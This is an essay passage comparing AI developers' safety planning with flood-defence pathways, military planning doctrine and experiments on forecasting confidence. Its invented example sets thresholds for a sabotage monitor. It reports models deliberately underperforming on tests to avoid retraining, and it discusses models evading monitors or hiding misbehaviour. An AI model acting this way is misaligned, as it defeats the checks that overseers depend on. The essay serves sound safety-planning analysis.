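Okafor can judge her trigger by how often it would be wrong, even though nobody knows that five misses are safe and six are not. If the monitor's true miss rate is 0.5 percent, chance alone will produce more than five misses in about 4 percent of tests, or about one false alarm every two years. If the true rate rises to 2 percent, a single test will catch the change about 93 percent of the time. A company that thinks the trigger gives too many false alarms or catches too few real changes can adjust the threshold or plant more sabotage.

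None of these numbers tests Okafor's assumption about real sabotage. She needs a separate signpost for that, and could perhaps get one by paying outsiders to invent attacks her own team has not thought of.

### From rivers to AI

Curran and colleagues say that pathways suit a single uncertain condition that moves in one direction, if planners can act faster than it changes. AI capability fits the first part of this description fairly well because it mostly moves in one direction. But the danger may come from several abilities at once, such as hacking and deceiving monitors, and each could need its own pathways map. Safety methods can also improve or get worse, so a method's line on the map may lengthen or shorten while the developer is relying on it.

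Speed is the more obvious difference. At the recent Dutch rate, the sea would rise by about eight centimetres during the thirty years it takes to build a barrier. During the ten months in the AI example, task length would grow more than fivefold if it doubled every four months. A review every ten years would be far too infrequent for an AI developer, and even one every six months might be too slow. Some responses in AI are also much quicker than building a barrier, since a company can switch off access to a model in hours. But the company has to start slower responses, such as negotiating with rivals or finding a new way to align models, long before the danger is clear.

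Curran and colleagues suggest treating extreme events as signals to revise the plan. After the 1953 flood killed more than 300 people in England and over 1,800 in the Netherlands, both countries built far better defences. An AI developer can learn in the same way from a small failure, such as a model deleting files it should not have touched, but not from a permanent loss of control, because nobody could revise the plan afterwards. Every trigger for that danger has to come before the failure, so waiting for evidence is an adaptive plan only if developers can find an earlier sign.

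Unlike the sea, an AI might also respond to being measured. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported an experiment in which models had to solve arithmetic problems and found a document saying that high scores would lead to retraining that removed their arithmetic ability. Several models then deliberately gave wrong answers. The setting was artificial and arithmetic is harmless, but the models defeated the kind of trigger that a developer might rely on, and more frequent tests would not have prevented this.

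Army planners already faced this kind of deception from human opponents. Dewar and colleagues mention enemies who send false messages and bank robbers with unloaded guns. They prefer signposts that are difficult to fake, but admit there may not be any. For AI, candidates include the computing power used in training and the number of months between new models. A model can't change either by answering test questions badly. Both are poorer guides to danger than a good test of ability, because a model's size may not reflect how dangerous it is. A developer could respond when either the test score or the computing power reached its trigger. This would cause more false alarms, but a model could no longer prevent the response simply by failing a test.

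## What military planning doctrine offers and where the comparison fails

People who argue about AI safety plans often credit Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian General Staff, with the line that no plan survives contact with the enemy. They also quote Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in Normandy and later US president, who said that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Both Anthropic and Kokotajlo have used Eisenhower's saying. Both soldiers prepared for war in great detail, though either line can sound like an excuse for writing nothing down.

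### What Moltke and Eisenhower meant

Moltke's claim is narrower than the popular version. In an 1871 essay on strategy, he wrote that a plan of operations never "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (1993 translation, quoted in the collection WIST). He thought that winning or losing a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what follows the first one.

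Moltke left open what depended on the enemy, but he planned closely what his own side controlled, including the deployment before that battle. He warned that an army can hardly ever make up for mistakes in its first deployment, and he noted that a staff can work it out long in advance. In 1870 his army used railway timetables to move about 460,000 men to the French frontier in eighteen days. A modern introduction to Moltke's *Memorandum on the Effect of Improvements in Firearms on Battlefield Tactics* credits his system of preparatory measures with making the victory over France possible.

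Eisenhower said "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" in a November 1957 speech, according to the Eisenhower Library. He was addressing the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of business executives who would help run the government in an emergency, and said he had heard the line in the Army long before. The version with "useless" and "indispensable" comes from Richard Nixon's 1962 memoir *Six Crises*, according to WIST (2010).

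Eisenhower argued that emergencies are unexpected by definition, so they never go the way anyone planned. In a passage quoted in Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything*, he says the first thing to do in an emergency is to throw the old plans out of the window, but that people who haven't been planning can't start work intelligently. For him, the benefit of planning was what it taught the planners.

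He illustrated this with a story summarized in *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (2019). Before the First World War, American instructors taught with maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers thought the region irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of a place in the United States. A few years later the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. The story shows how hard it is to tell in advance which details will matter, but it is an odd fit for the saying, because the old maps would have been useful.

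Eisenhower was thoroughly trained in writing plans. *Eisenhower and the Interwar AWC*, a study of the US Army War College, describes the course he took there in 1927–28 as rigorous and organized around war planning. A developer can't fairly cite him as a reason to skip planning, since only people who have done the planning get the benefit he described.

### How American doctrine divides up a plan

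The US armed forces set out their approach to planning in Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0). The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* dates a revision to December 2020. Outsiders can't easily check for a newer edition because the Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the full list of current publications on a site that requires a military card. The Joint Chiefs describe all such doctrine as official advice that a commander may overrule.

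A plan under JP 5-0 starts with the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and what the situation should look like at the end. Planners then list their assumptions, each of which must be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. They are supposed to keep trying to replace these assumptions with facts. If an important assumption could turn out false, they prepare a branch to the plan for that case.

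A branch changes the course of the present operation. A sequel is the next operation, and it depends on whether the present one ends in victory, defeat or stalemate. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can happen without a good sequel. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, following a plan that officers had revised for more than a year, but the planning for governing the country afterwards was thin and rested on optimistic assumptions. Strategies for beating China to human-level AI can also lack a good plan for what to do after winning.

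Planners cannot prepare for every sequence of outcomes. If each operation can end in three ways, five operations in a row have 3⁵, or 243, possible sequences. JP 5-0 deals with this partly by allowing plans at four levels of detail. The right-hand column shows what a developer might prepare at each level in case someone steals one of its models.

| Level | Military product | Invented example for a stolen model |
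|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate: possible courses of action, briefly compared | Two pages comparing public disclosure, a quiet investigation and a request for government help |
| 2 | Base plan: the chosen concept, main forces and rough timeline | The company will tell the government within a day and the public within a week |
| 3 | Concept plan: the base plan with selected annexes | The same, with legal advice and draft announcements |
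| 4 | Operation plan: the full plan with all relevant annexes, including a schedule for moving forces | The same, with names, phone numbers and an hour-by-hour schedule for the first three days |

A planner can therefore write the first move at level 4 and leave a distant sequel at level 1. This answers the charge of false precision well, because the reader can see which parts the planners have worked out and which they have only sketched. A developer could likewise plan for its next model at level 4 and for superintelligence at level 1.

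The US military has also had trouble with too much structure in its plans. National Defense University Press (2017) reported that the 2017 edition of JP 5-0 dropped fixed phases from strategic plans. Plans at that level have to give the president and the defense secretary options for escalating or backing down, and a standard sequence of six phases made that harder. Phases stayed in use at lower levels, where units have to coordinate their movements.

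### Decision points

JP 5-0 defines a decision point as a point in space and time at which the commander expects to make a key decision about a course of action. The staff works out in advance what the commander will need to know by then. Some of this information concerns the enemy and the surroundings, and some concerns the commander's own forces. Intelligence officers also note the latest time each answer would still be useful for the decision.

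The Normandy landings are a good example, though they predate the modern vocabulary. The Allies needed moonlight for the airborne troops and low water soon after dawn, which limited them to 5, 6 or 7 June 1944. Eisenhower had already put off the landing from the 5th because of a storm. On the evening of 4 June his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, forecast a short break in the weather. The naval commander, Bertram Ramsay, warned that part of the fleet needed its orders within half an hour to land on the 6th. Eisenhower decided to go rather than wait about two weeks for the next suitable tides, and he confirmed the order early the next morning.

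Planners chose those dates without a weather forecast. They knew only that the weather would matter, who would judge it, how late he could decide and what his options were. In adaptive planning terms, the forecast was a signpost. A decision point specifies who must decide based on the signpost, and by when.

### Mission command

A commander can't make every decision, especially once communications fail. Under mission command, the commander sets the purpose and leaves the method to subordinates. The idea owes a lot to the Prussian army, where Moltke wanted an order to contain everything that subordinates could not decide for themselves and nothing else.

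Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross the river, and she discovers that the enemy is wading across two kilometres upstream. Because she knows the purpose of the order, she moves her company to the crossing. If she had been told only to hold the bridge, she might have stayed there while the enemy crossed.

Stating the purpose of an order would also help an AI developer. A tester told to run five evaluations before a release might notice that the model recognizes all five as tests. If he knows that the purpose is to find out whether the model would sabotage real work, he can stop and design better ones. With only a detailed checklist, he could complete all five without finding that out.

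Mission command depends on subordinates who are competent and want what the commander wants. Staff who own shares in the company may not be neutral about a delay, and the difficulty is much greater when the subordinate is an AI. OpenAI and *AI 2040* both count on AIs to help with alignment. Under mission command, a developer would give a model a purpose and let it choose the method without knowing whether it is loyal. Until the developer can establish that loyalty, narrow orders and close checks seem safer, though they also give up some of the help the model could provide.

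### The timetables of 1914

Germany went to war in 1914 with a detailed plan and no alternative to it. According to GHDI's *Der Schlieffen-Plan*, from an archive of German historical documents, the general Alfred von Schlieffen feared a simultaneous war against France and Russia. In 1905 he proposed a surprise attack on France through neutral Belgium and the Netherlands. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, decided to spare the Netherlands. This left the army a narrow route past the Belgian fortress city of Liège, which it had to seize within days of mobilizing, so diplomats had almost no time.

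The elder Moltke had planned differently for the same two enemies. StrategyPage, a military history site, describes a plan that kept nine army corps in the west and sent the other nine against Russia. The General Staff kept updating a plan for a large eastern deployment until 1913.

On 1 August 1914 a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested, wrongly, that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser told the younger Moltke to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, and that trying would produce an armed mob without supplies. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. By that night the hope of keeping France out had collapsed, and the army went west, with a train crossing the main railway bridge at Cologne about every ten minutes for more than two weeks.

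Historians disagree about how far the timetables were to blame for the war. In *War by Time-Table* (1969), A. J. P. Taylor argued that railway schedules had forced the war on Europe's statesmen. Marc Trachtenberg later replied that the statesmen understood what mobilization would lead to and chose to risk it. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the army's railway section, also disagreed with Moltke, and argued in a book after the war that the trains could have taken most of the army east.

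Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that there was no Schlieffen plan in the usual sense, and that the 1905 memorandum was a case for a bigger army. Other historians, including Terence Holmes and Annika Mombauer, reject this. The campaign was less rigid after its opening. In late August, Moltke thought he had nearly won in France and sent two corps east, and his right wing then turned in front of Paris instead of going around it.

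Germany's trouble on 1 August came from having only one timetable, as well as from how detailed it was. No army could have moved that many men by rail without a timetable, and the elder Moltke's success in 1870 depended on one. Maintaining a second would have taken a lot of work, because the staff had to rework its deployment plans every year. An AI developer with a small safety team would face a similar choice about how many branches it has the staff to keep ready.

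Alternative plans also help only if someone willing to use them has the power to do so. *War Without Policy*, a study of the German army from 1866 to 1914, argues that the army rejected the idea that policy should come before military planning. If that is right, a second timetable might have changed little, because the generals would not have wanted politicians to choose between the two. A company could have the same problem if it prepared a pause that only its product managers could order.

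### A decision point for an AI developer

Okafor's team, from the earlier example, tests a monitor by hiding sabotage in a model's work. Suppose her company wants its new model to start changing its successors' training code on 30 June. Lindgren, the chief scientist, has three prepared options: let the model change the code freely with the monitor running, have twelve engineers check every change first, or give the model no access.

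The engineers need fourteen days of training, so Lindgren must decide by 16 June. Okafor's test of the monitor takes eleven days, so it has to start by 5 June. If it starts on 12 June, Lindgren will have to decide without the results.

| Part | Normandy, 1944 | Invented AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to land on 6 June | How much access the model gets |
| Observation | Weather forecast for the Channel | Planted acts the monitor misses, out of 500 |
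| State of own side | Troops and ships ready to sail | Twelve engineers free to check changes |
| Deadline | Evening of 4 June | 16 June |
| Decision-maker | Eisenhower | Lindgren, or a named deputy |
| Options | Land, or wait about two weeks | Free access, checked access or none |
| If no order comes | The fleet doesn't sail for the 6th | The model gets no access |

Lindgren and Okafor agree beforehand that up to five misses will mean free access, six to fifteen checked access, and more than fifteen no access. If the monitor's true miss rate is 2 percent, it will miss ten acts on average, but chance will give the model free access about 7 percent of the time and no access about 5 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, nearly nine in ten, the engineers will check its work. If 7 percent is too high, the company can plant more acts or lower the first threshold.

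The last row of the table may matter most. Tests break down, results are often ambiguous, and a company eager to launch may treat a missing result as a pass. Writing down the default in May means nobody has to persuade the company otherwise on 16 June.

Lindgren also has a one-page sequel for September. If the engineers find no sabotage in three months, she will consider giving the model more freedom. If they find any, she will remove the model and begin an investigation. She leaves the page rough because what the engineers learn by September will probably change it.

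### Who makes the comparison

AI safety writers usually borrow only the sayings from military planning. The AI Futures Project makes a fuller comparison in a footnote to its essay on scenario scrutiny. It imagines a general who says which army group will land on which beach, which city it will take by what date, and where it will dig in against a counterattack. Another general proposes to land everyone in one place and drive to the capital. The project thinks generals should compare plans in roughly as much detail as the first general gives, with some account of how the enemy might react, and that AI policy deserves the same treatment.

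The footnote supports detailed plans only as a way of choosing between proposals, and the first general could still lose. The comparison also leaves out the general's knowledge of what an army group can do and where the beaches are.

Others have borrowed from emergency planning instead. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, where people prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. They asked how the US government would cope if a developer lost control of an AI, a foreign power stole a model, or users got around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. They recommended formal plans for such cases, with triggers for activating them, regular drills, and a clear division of duties between departments.

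In Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees are alarmed, but no decision-maker hears their warning because they don't know whom in the government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency, as well as government auditors inside the companies. These measures take less effort than aligning a superintelligence and can be set up without a forecast. Clymer's advice to an imaginary developer, which includes rules of thumb, takes a somewhat similar approach.

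### Where the comparison breaks down

Armies can rehearse against people playing the enemy. American brigades, for example, train in the California desert against a resident force that usually knows the ground better than they do. Okafor's planted sabotage is a similar rehearsal, and a company can also drill the steps for shutting a model down. But the people playing the enemy are about as clever as a real one, and nobody can play a superintelligence. A developer can therefore rehearse its own procedures much better than it can rehearse a conflict with a superintelligence.

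The long record of past wars helps military planners less than it seems to. By 1914 every general staff in Europe had studied the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, and most still expected a short war. Nuclear planners had almost no record to study. Around 1960 the United States had essentially one plan for all-out nuclear war, and it called for striking China even if only the Soviet Union was fighting. Later governments spent decades adding branches to the plan. Nuclear war planning may be the closest military parallel to planning for superintelligence, and it is discouraging because nobody knows whether those branches would have worked.

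Another difference is how far a leader's command extends. Eisenhower had to manage quarrelsome allies, but once he gave the order, the fleets and armies moved. An AI company's chief executive can give orders only within the company. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, evaluations show that the model has dangerous abilities, and the developer doubts that its safeguards are good enough. The developer uses the model anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor would otherwise build something similar and overtake it. A precisely defined decision point would not necessarily have helped, because the developer already had the observation and the decision-maker and still did not choose the safe option. Lindgren's third option, no access, is worth preparing only if the company would accept falling behind for a while.

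The comparison also fails on secrecy, because an army hides its plans from the enemy, whereas critics want AI developers to publish theirs so that outsiders can check them. If the opponent is a misaligned model, it may have read the published plan during training, or may work on the company systems where the unpublished parts are kept. A developer can publish its thresholds and options but hide the exact tests, as Okafor hides her planted acts. That protects her test only as long as the model can't access her files.

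Soldiers usually find out soon whether they have succeeded. Moltke was badly wrong about this in late August 1914, but the French counterattack on the Marne showed his mistake less than two weeks later. A developer whose model behaves well for a year may have aligned it, or the model may be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. JP 5-0's sequels assume that the commander can tell victory from defeat. Lindgren's September page makes the same assumption when it treats three months without detected sabotage as a good sign.

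The most serious difference is that an AI developer may not get another attempt, because no new plan could reverse a permanent loss of control. Before the Normandy landings, Eisenhower wrote a short note taking the blame in case they failed. If they had, thousands would have died and the Allies might have lost a year, but they would still have had armies in Britain and could have tried again.

Moltke's saying that no plan survives first contact with the enemy is a weaker argument against detailed safety plans if the first serious AI failure might be the last. Moltke could leave the later part of a campaign open because he expected to be there to direct it. In that case, a developer would have to do all its useful work before the failure, in the stage that Moltke planned down to the individual train. But the developer has no figure for whether its alignment methods will hold, as Moltke had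 for how many men a train could carry.

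## Experiments on whether detail raises or corrects confidence

Opponents of detailed plans say writing one makes people too sure of it, while supporters say writing one shows people where the plan is weak. Psychologists have tested versions of both claims since the 1970s. The results depend on the kind of detail and on whether people wrote the plan or only read it.

### When a story seems more likely than its ending

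Adding an event to a prediction can never make the prediction more probable. For any events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A).

People often judge otherwise, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The longer story had to be the less likely one, but its average estimate was 0.47 percent, against 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

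The added detail seems to matter most when it looks like a cause. In another test, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the question was about one man having a heart attack and a different, unrelated man being over 55, only 29 percent made the corresponding mistake.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that a detailed plan can seem more likely to succeed than it is. The steps to success each seem likely and together make a coherent story, while the plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. A reader who finds every step of a ten-step plan convincing may never multiply the steps' probabilities to see how often such plans fail.

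The Istanbul result can be read more favourably. Each forecaster saw only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who had not thought of Poland learned from the longer question how relations might break down, and could reasonably have raised their estimate. On this reading, the extra detail corrected an oversight that lowered the estimates for the short question. The experiment shows that the two averages can't both be right, but not which one was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probability.

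Experimenters have reproduced the conjunction fallacy many times, but how often people commit it depends on the wording. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65 percent of students gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25 percent did so when asked for the number of men out of 100. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the dispute with some sympathy for both sides. In joint experiments in 2001, Kahneman and Gigerenzer's colleague Ralph Hertwig found that people still made the error with some frequency wordings. Asking "in how many of 100 such futures would this happen?" is still an easy precaution for anyone judging a scenario.

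### Imagining one future, or several

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this risk in its own method.

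Imagining a second outcome seems to reduce confidence in the first. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman reported in 1995 that students who explained one possible result came to expect it, but explaining a second plausible result largely removed the effect. This supports the AI Futures Project's advice to write many scenarios.

But considering several scenarios can cause a different error. Philip Tetlock asked specialists to judge possible futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, as he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he divided these futures into more specific scenarios, the specialists found something plausible in each, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 percent. Anyone who writes five scenarios for AI should therefore check that the probabilities, including one for "none of these", add up to 100 percent.

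### Why people finish late

The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students near the end of their degrees when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. They also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students met them.

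The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer than others usually did. Increasing every prediction by about two thirds would have brought the average close to the actual average. But knowing how much to add requires a record of how far earlier students overran their predictions.

Buehler and colleagues then recorded other students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish a piece of coursework. On average, 71 percent of their remarks were about how they would do the work, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and hardly any were about past delays. When asked directly about past delays, students tended to blame temporary circumstances.

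In a further experiment, 123 students had to complete a one-hour computer exercise within one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish, and 29 percent of them finished by then. A second group first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished, and 38 percent of them met their predictions. A third group also wrote a plausible story, based on their experience, in which they finished this exercise as late as usual, and 60 percent of them met their predictions.

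The correction was therefore also a detailed story, but one about delay. It stopped the students from being too optimistic on average, but some were now too pessimistic, and the average error was just under two days with or without the story. A developer that needs a monitor ready before a new model arrives might accept this, since having it a week early is much better than having it a week late.

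### Two ways to plan Christmas shopping

Two experiments on Christmas shopping had opposite results. In one, which Eliezer Yudkowsky describes in his essay *Planning Fallacy*, Buehler and his colleagues asked some people to write down exactly where, when and how they would shop. These people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people without such a plan expected to finish four days before. Both groups actually finished about three days before.

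In the other experiment, from 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans had some people list everyone they needed to buy a present for. Those people expected the shopping to take longer than people who made no list did, according to *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas. Kruger and Evans found the same with getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. Estimates were also less biased after participants listed the parts of the task, and the listing had more effect when the task had more parts.

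The difference probably arises because a schedule describes the work going well, while a list reminds people how much work there is. For example, a developer could write the schedule "evaluation in March, fixes in April, release in May", or it could list the 14 things that have to happen before anyone can trust the evaluation.

Listing a task's steps doesn't always lengthen time estimates, however. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 Italian students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Mentioning the italics and boldface, which are quick to add, led to shorter estimates than mentioning nothing. Mentioning the awkward phonetic symbols led to longer estimates than mentioning the italics. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that listing raises estimates only when the uncertainty seems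 to come from chance, and at least one online experiment with paid workers found no significant benefit from breaking up a to-do list. So listing steps probably can lengthen estimates, but the effect easily disappears. A developer's list should concentrate on slow and easily forgotten steps, such as hiring people with security clearances, because reminding staff of quick ones might make them more optimistic.

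The direction of planning may matter too. *Backward planning*, a later paper that Buehler co-wrote, reports four experiments in which people planned a task either forwards or backwards from its completion. Those who planned backwards predicted later finishing times, apparently because they noticed more obstacles. OpenAI gives up this benefit by preferring small steps. In the company's defence, nobody knows what a safe superintelligence looks like, so it is harder to plan backwards from one than from a student's finished essay.

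### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the exercise and traced its scientific basis to *Back to the Future*, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain past and future events, some certain and some only possible. People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when they took the event as certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference.

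Klein wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that the method makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That claim goes beyond the experiment, which measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test, giving 178 students a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than criticizing it or listing its pros and cons did. The study wasn't independent, since Klein had invented the premortem. Nobody carried out the plan, so the study also can't show that the less confident students were more accurate.

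Assuming that a plan has failed may be important because people easily dismiss a failure that is merely possible. Ian Newby-Clark and colleagues, including Buehler, found in 2000 that students could write pessimistic scenarios for their own assignments and then ignore them when they predicted their finishing dates. In a premortem, people can't argue that the failure won't happen, because the exercise begins by assuming that it has.

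A list of failures can also give false reassurance by seeming complete. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave this branch about 8 percent of the failures. Others saw a diagram with several major branches missing. They should have given "all other problems" about 47 percent, but they gave it 14 percent. Car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

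This may be the most worrying of these experiments for AI, because the mechanics knew cars and still did not notice what was missing. A team planning for superintelligence has never seen one fail. If the team lists eight ways of losing control, it will probably become less confident but still underestimate the risk from those it left out.

### Testing whether a number is too exact

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether exact probabilities in world politics are arbitrary. They used 888,328 forecasts on questions such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date, from a tournament that US intelligence sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to a small number of categories, including the seven that intelligence analysts express with phrases such as "very unlikely". Rounding consistently made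 the forecasts less accurate, including those with less extreme probabilities, those on longer-range questions and those by ordinary forecasters.

The reason is easiest to see with a common scoring rule, in which a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast f and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the event really has probability p, the average penalty is

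p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance to events that happen 2 percent of the time. Her average squared error is 0.0196. If an editor rounds all her forecasts to 10 percent, the error rises to 0.026, about a third worse. But if these events happen 10 percent of the time, the rounding improves her forecasts. Rounding can therefore test for false precision. If a set of forecasts does no worse after rounding, the extra digits carried no useful information.

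The test requires known outcomes, usually many of them. Most tournament questions had a clear answer within about a year, so forecasters could learn from their scores. Nobody can score a forecast about controlling superintelligence in time to learn from it. The available estimates also differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Given this eightfold gap between the groups, the second digit in 0.38 adds little useful information.

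Friedman and colleagues therefore refute the general claim that putting numbers on complicated political events is spurious. They do not settle whether a number for an unprecedented event is informative. A developer could still apply their test to parts of its plan. Okafor, for instance, could predict each month how many planted acts of sabotage the monitor will miss and whether the next evaluation will finish on time. After two or three years she would have some idea of how precise her forecasts should be, though a good record on monitors would not show that she could reliably forecast superintelligence.

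### What readers infer from exact numbers

Readers seem to treat precision as a sign of confidence. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in 2014 that people thought advisers who gave more exact estimates were more confident, and were more inclined to follow their advice. If a developer says its monitor catches 94.7 percent of sabotage, readers may assume it has good grounds for the decimal.

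Admitting uncertainty doesn't necessarily damage a developer's credibility. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website and a preregistered repeat with a national sample. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of the figures' uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust little or not at all.

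These ranges described things that statisticians can measure. A company that put the risk of catastrophe "between 1 and 30 percent" would be admitting far more ignorance than statisticians do when they estimate migration, and readers care much more about catastrophe. The company might well lose trust, though perhaps because the risk is alarming rather than because the range is wide.

In 2018, Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies closer to the case of a forecast, in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were not sure. But they did not mind advisers who gave a range or a probability, and when they had to choose, they tended to prefer these advisers to ones who claimed certainty. An adviser could therefore sound confident while being honest about the odds, which weakens the excuse that the public would not accept a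 plan with honest ranges.

National security professionals reacted to numbers more cautiously than critics of precision would expect. In experiments that Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2017, professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to approve risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. An AI developer might respond by having its staff write down probabilities, tracking how accurate they are, and training anyone who is regularly overconfident.

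### From students to AI companies

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or a few weeks and involved students with little at stake. Evidence from workplaces is less consistent. Buehler and colleagues cite a study in which engineers regularly underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. But *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the Project Management Institute, reports two datasets on organisations' projects, one of which shows little or no planning fallacy. Experienced companies that keep records may estimate more accurately than students writing a thesis.

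An organisation also has reasons to mislead that a student does not. Buehler and colleagues point out that supporters of large public projects may deliberately understate costs to win approval. A premortem can correct an honest mistake about a release date, but it would do little to correct a date that managers chose to please investors.

Outsiders' estimates are a partial remedy. In the last of their studies, Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when other people would finish the computer exercise. The observers relied more on those people's past performance than the people themselves had, and predicted that they would finish later than they actually did. Outside reviewers of an AI safety plan might likewise be too pessimistic. A developer could still learn from comparing their estimate with its own, particularly if it recorded both and later checked them against the outcome.

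The most reliable correction for the planning fallacy is to ask how similar projects went, but *Backward planning* notes that comparable projects are rarely available. A developer has them for evaluations, security upgrades and model releases, but not for the last stage of a plan for superintelligence, so it must rely on weaker methods there, such as premortems, lists and ranges.

The experiments therefore support opponents of detailed plans on one kind of detail, a single vivid account of everything going right. A month-by-month story in which Okafor's monitor works, the engineers finish their training and the new model behaves well would probably make her colleagues overconfident. A list of the slow steps, a separate account of how the monitor failed, and a miss rate given as a range are also more detailed than a promise to be responsible, but they would more likely make her colleagues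 cautious.

Nobody seems to have tested this with an actual AI safety plan, though a developer easily could. Before its next release, it could ask half of its safety staff for the chance that the evaluations will finish on time and catch a known fault. The other half would answer the same question after spending an hour imagining that the evaluations had failed and explaining why. After repeating this for a few releases, the company would know which half gave more accurate estimates.

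## Why people carry on with a failing plan

The experiments on confidence mostly end once people have made a prediction, but someone carrying out a plan also has to notice when it is failing and give it up. Even airline pilots show plan continuation bias, the tendency to carry on with a plan after changing conditions have made it unsafe. They do so despite having thousands of hours of practice and written rules about when to abandon a landing, and even though their own lives depend on the decision.

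### American Airlines Flight 1420

On the night of 1 June 1999, an American Airlines jet flew from Dallas to Little Rock, Arkansas, as thunderstorms approached the city. The times below come from a talk by the NASA scientist Key Dismukes, *Human Error or System Error* (2009).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:40 | The flight leaves Dallas more than two hours late. |
| 22:54 | The airline's dispatcher reports storms to the left and right but clear weather at Little Rock, and suggests hurrying. The crew conclude from their radar that they have time to land. |
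| 23:39 | The controller reports a change of wind and, 13 seconds later, a wind-shear alert containing nine pieces of information. The crew ask for a runway better aligned with the wind. The detour points their radar away from the airport for seven minutes. |
| 23:44 | The crew lose sight of the airport and ask for an instrument approach, which takes them deeper into the storm. They request a short route, which leaves them less time. |
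| 23:47 | Gusts reach 45 knots. The first officer repeats the wind direction wrongly, and the controller doesn't notice. The first officer lowers the landing gear but forgets to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help the aircraft brake. |
| 23:50:20 | The aircraft touches down and swerves. The spoilers don't open. |
| 23:50:44 | The aircraft hits a structure beyond the runway. |

The crash killed the captain and ten passengers. Official investigators listed fatigue as a contributing factor, along with stress from the crew's "intent to land under the circumstances", according to Air Facts Journal's *Know when to fold em* (2018).

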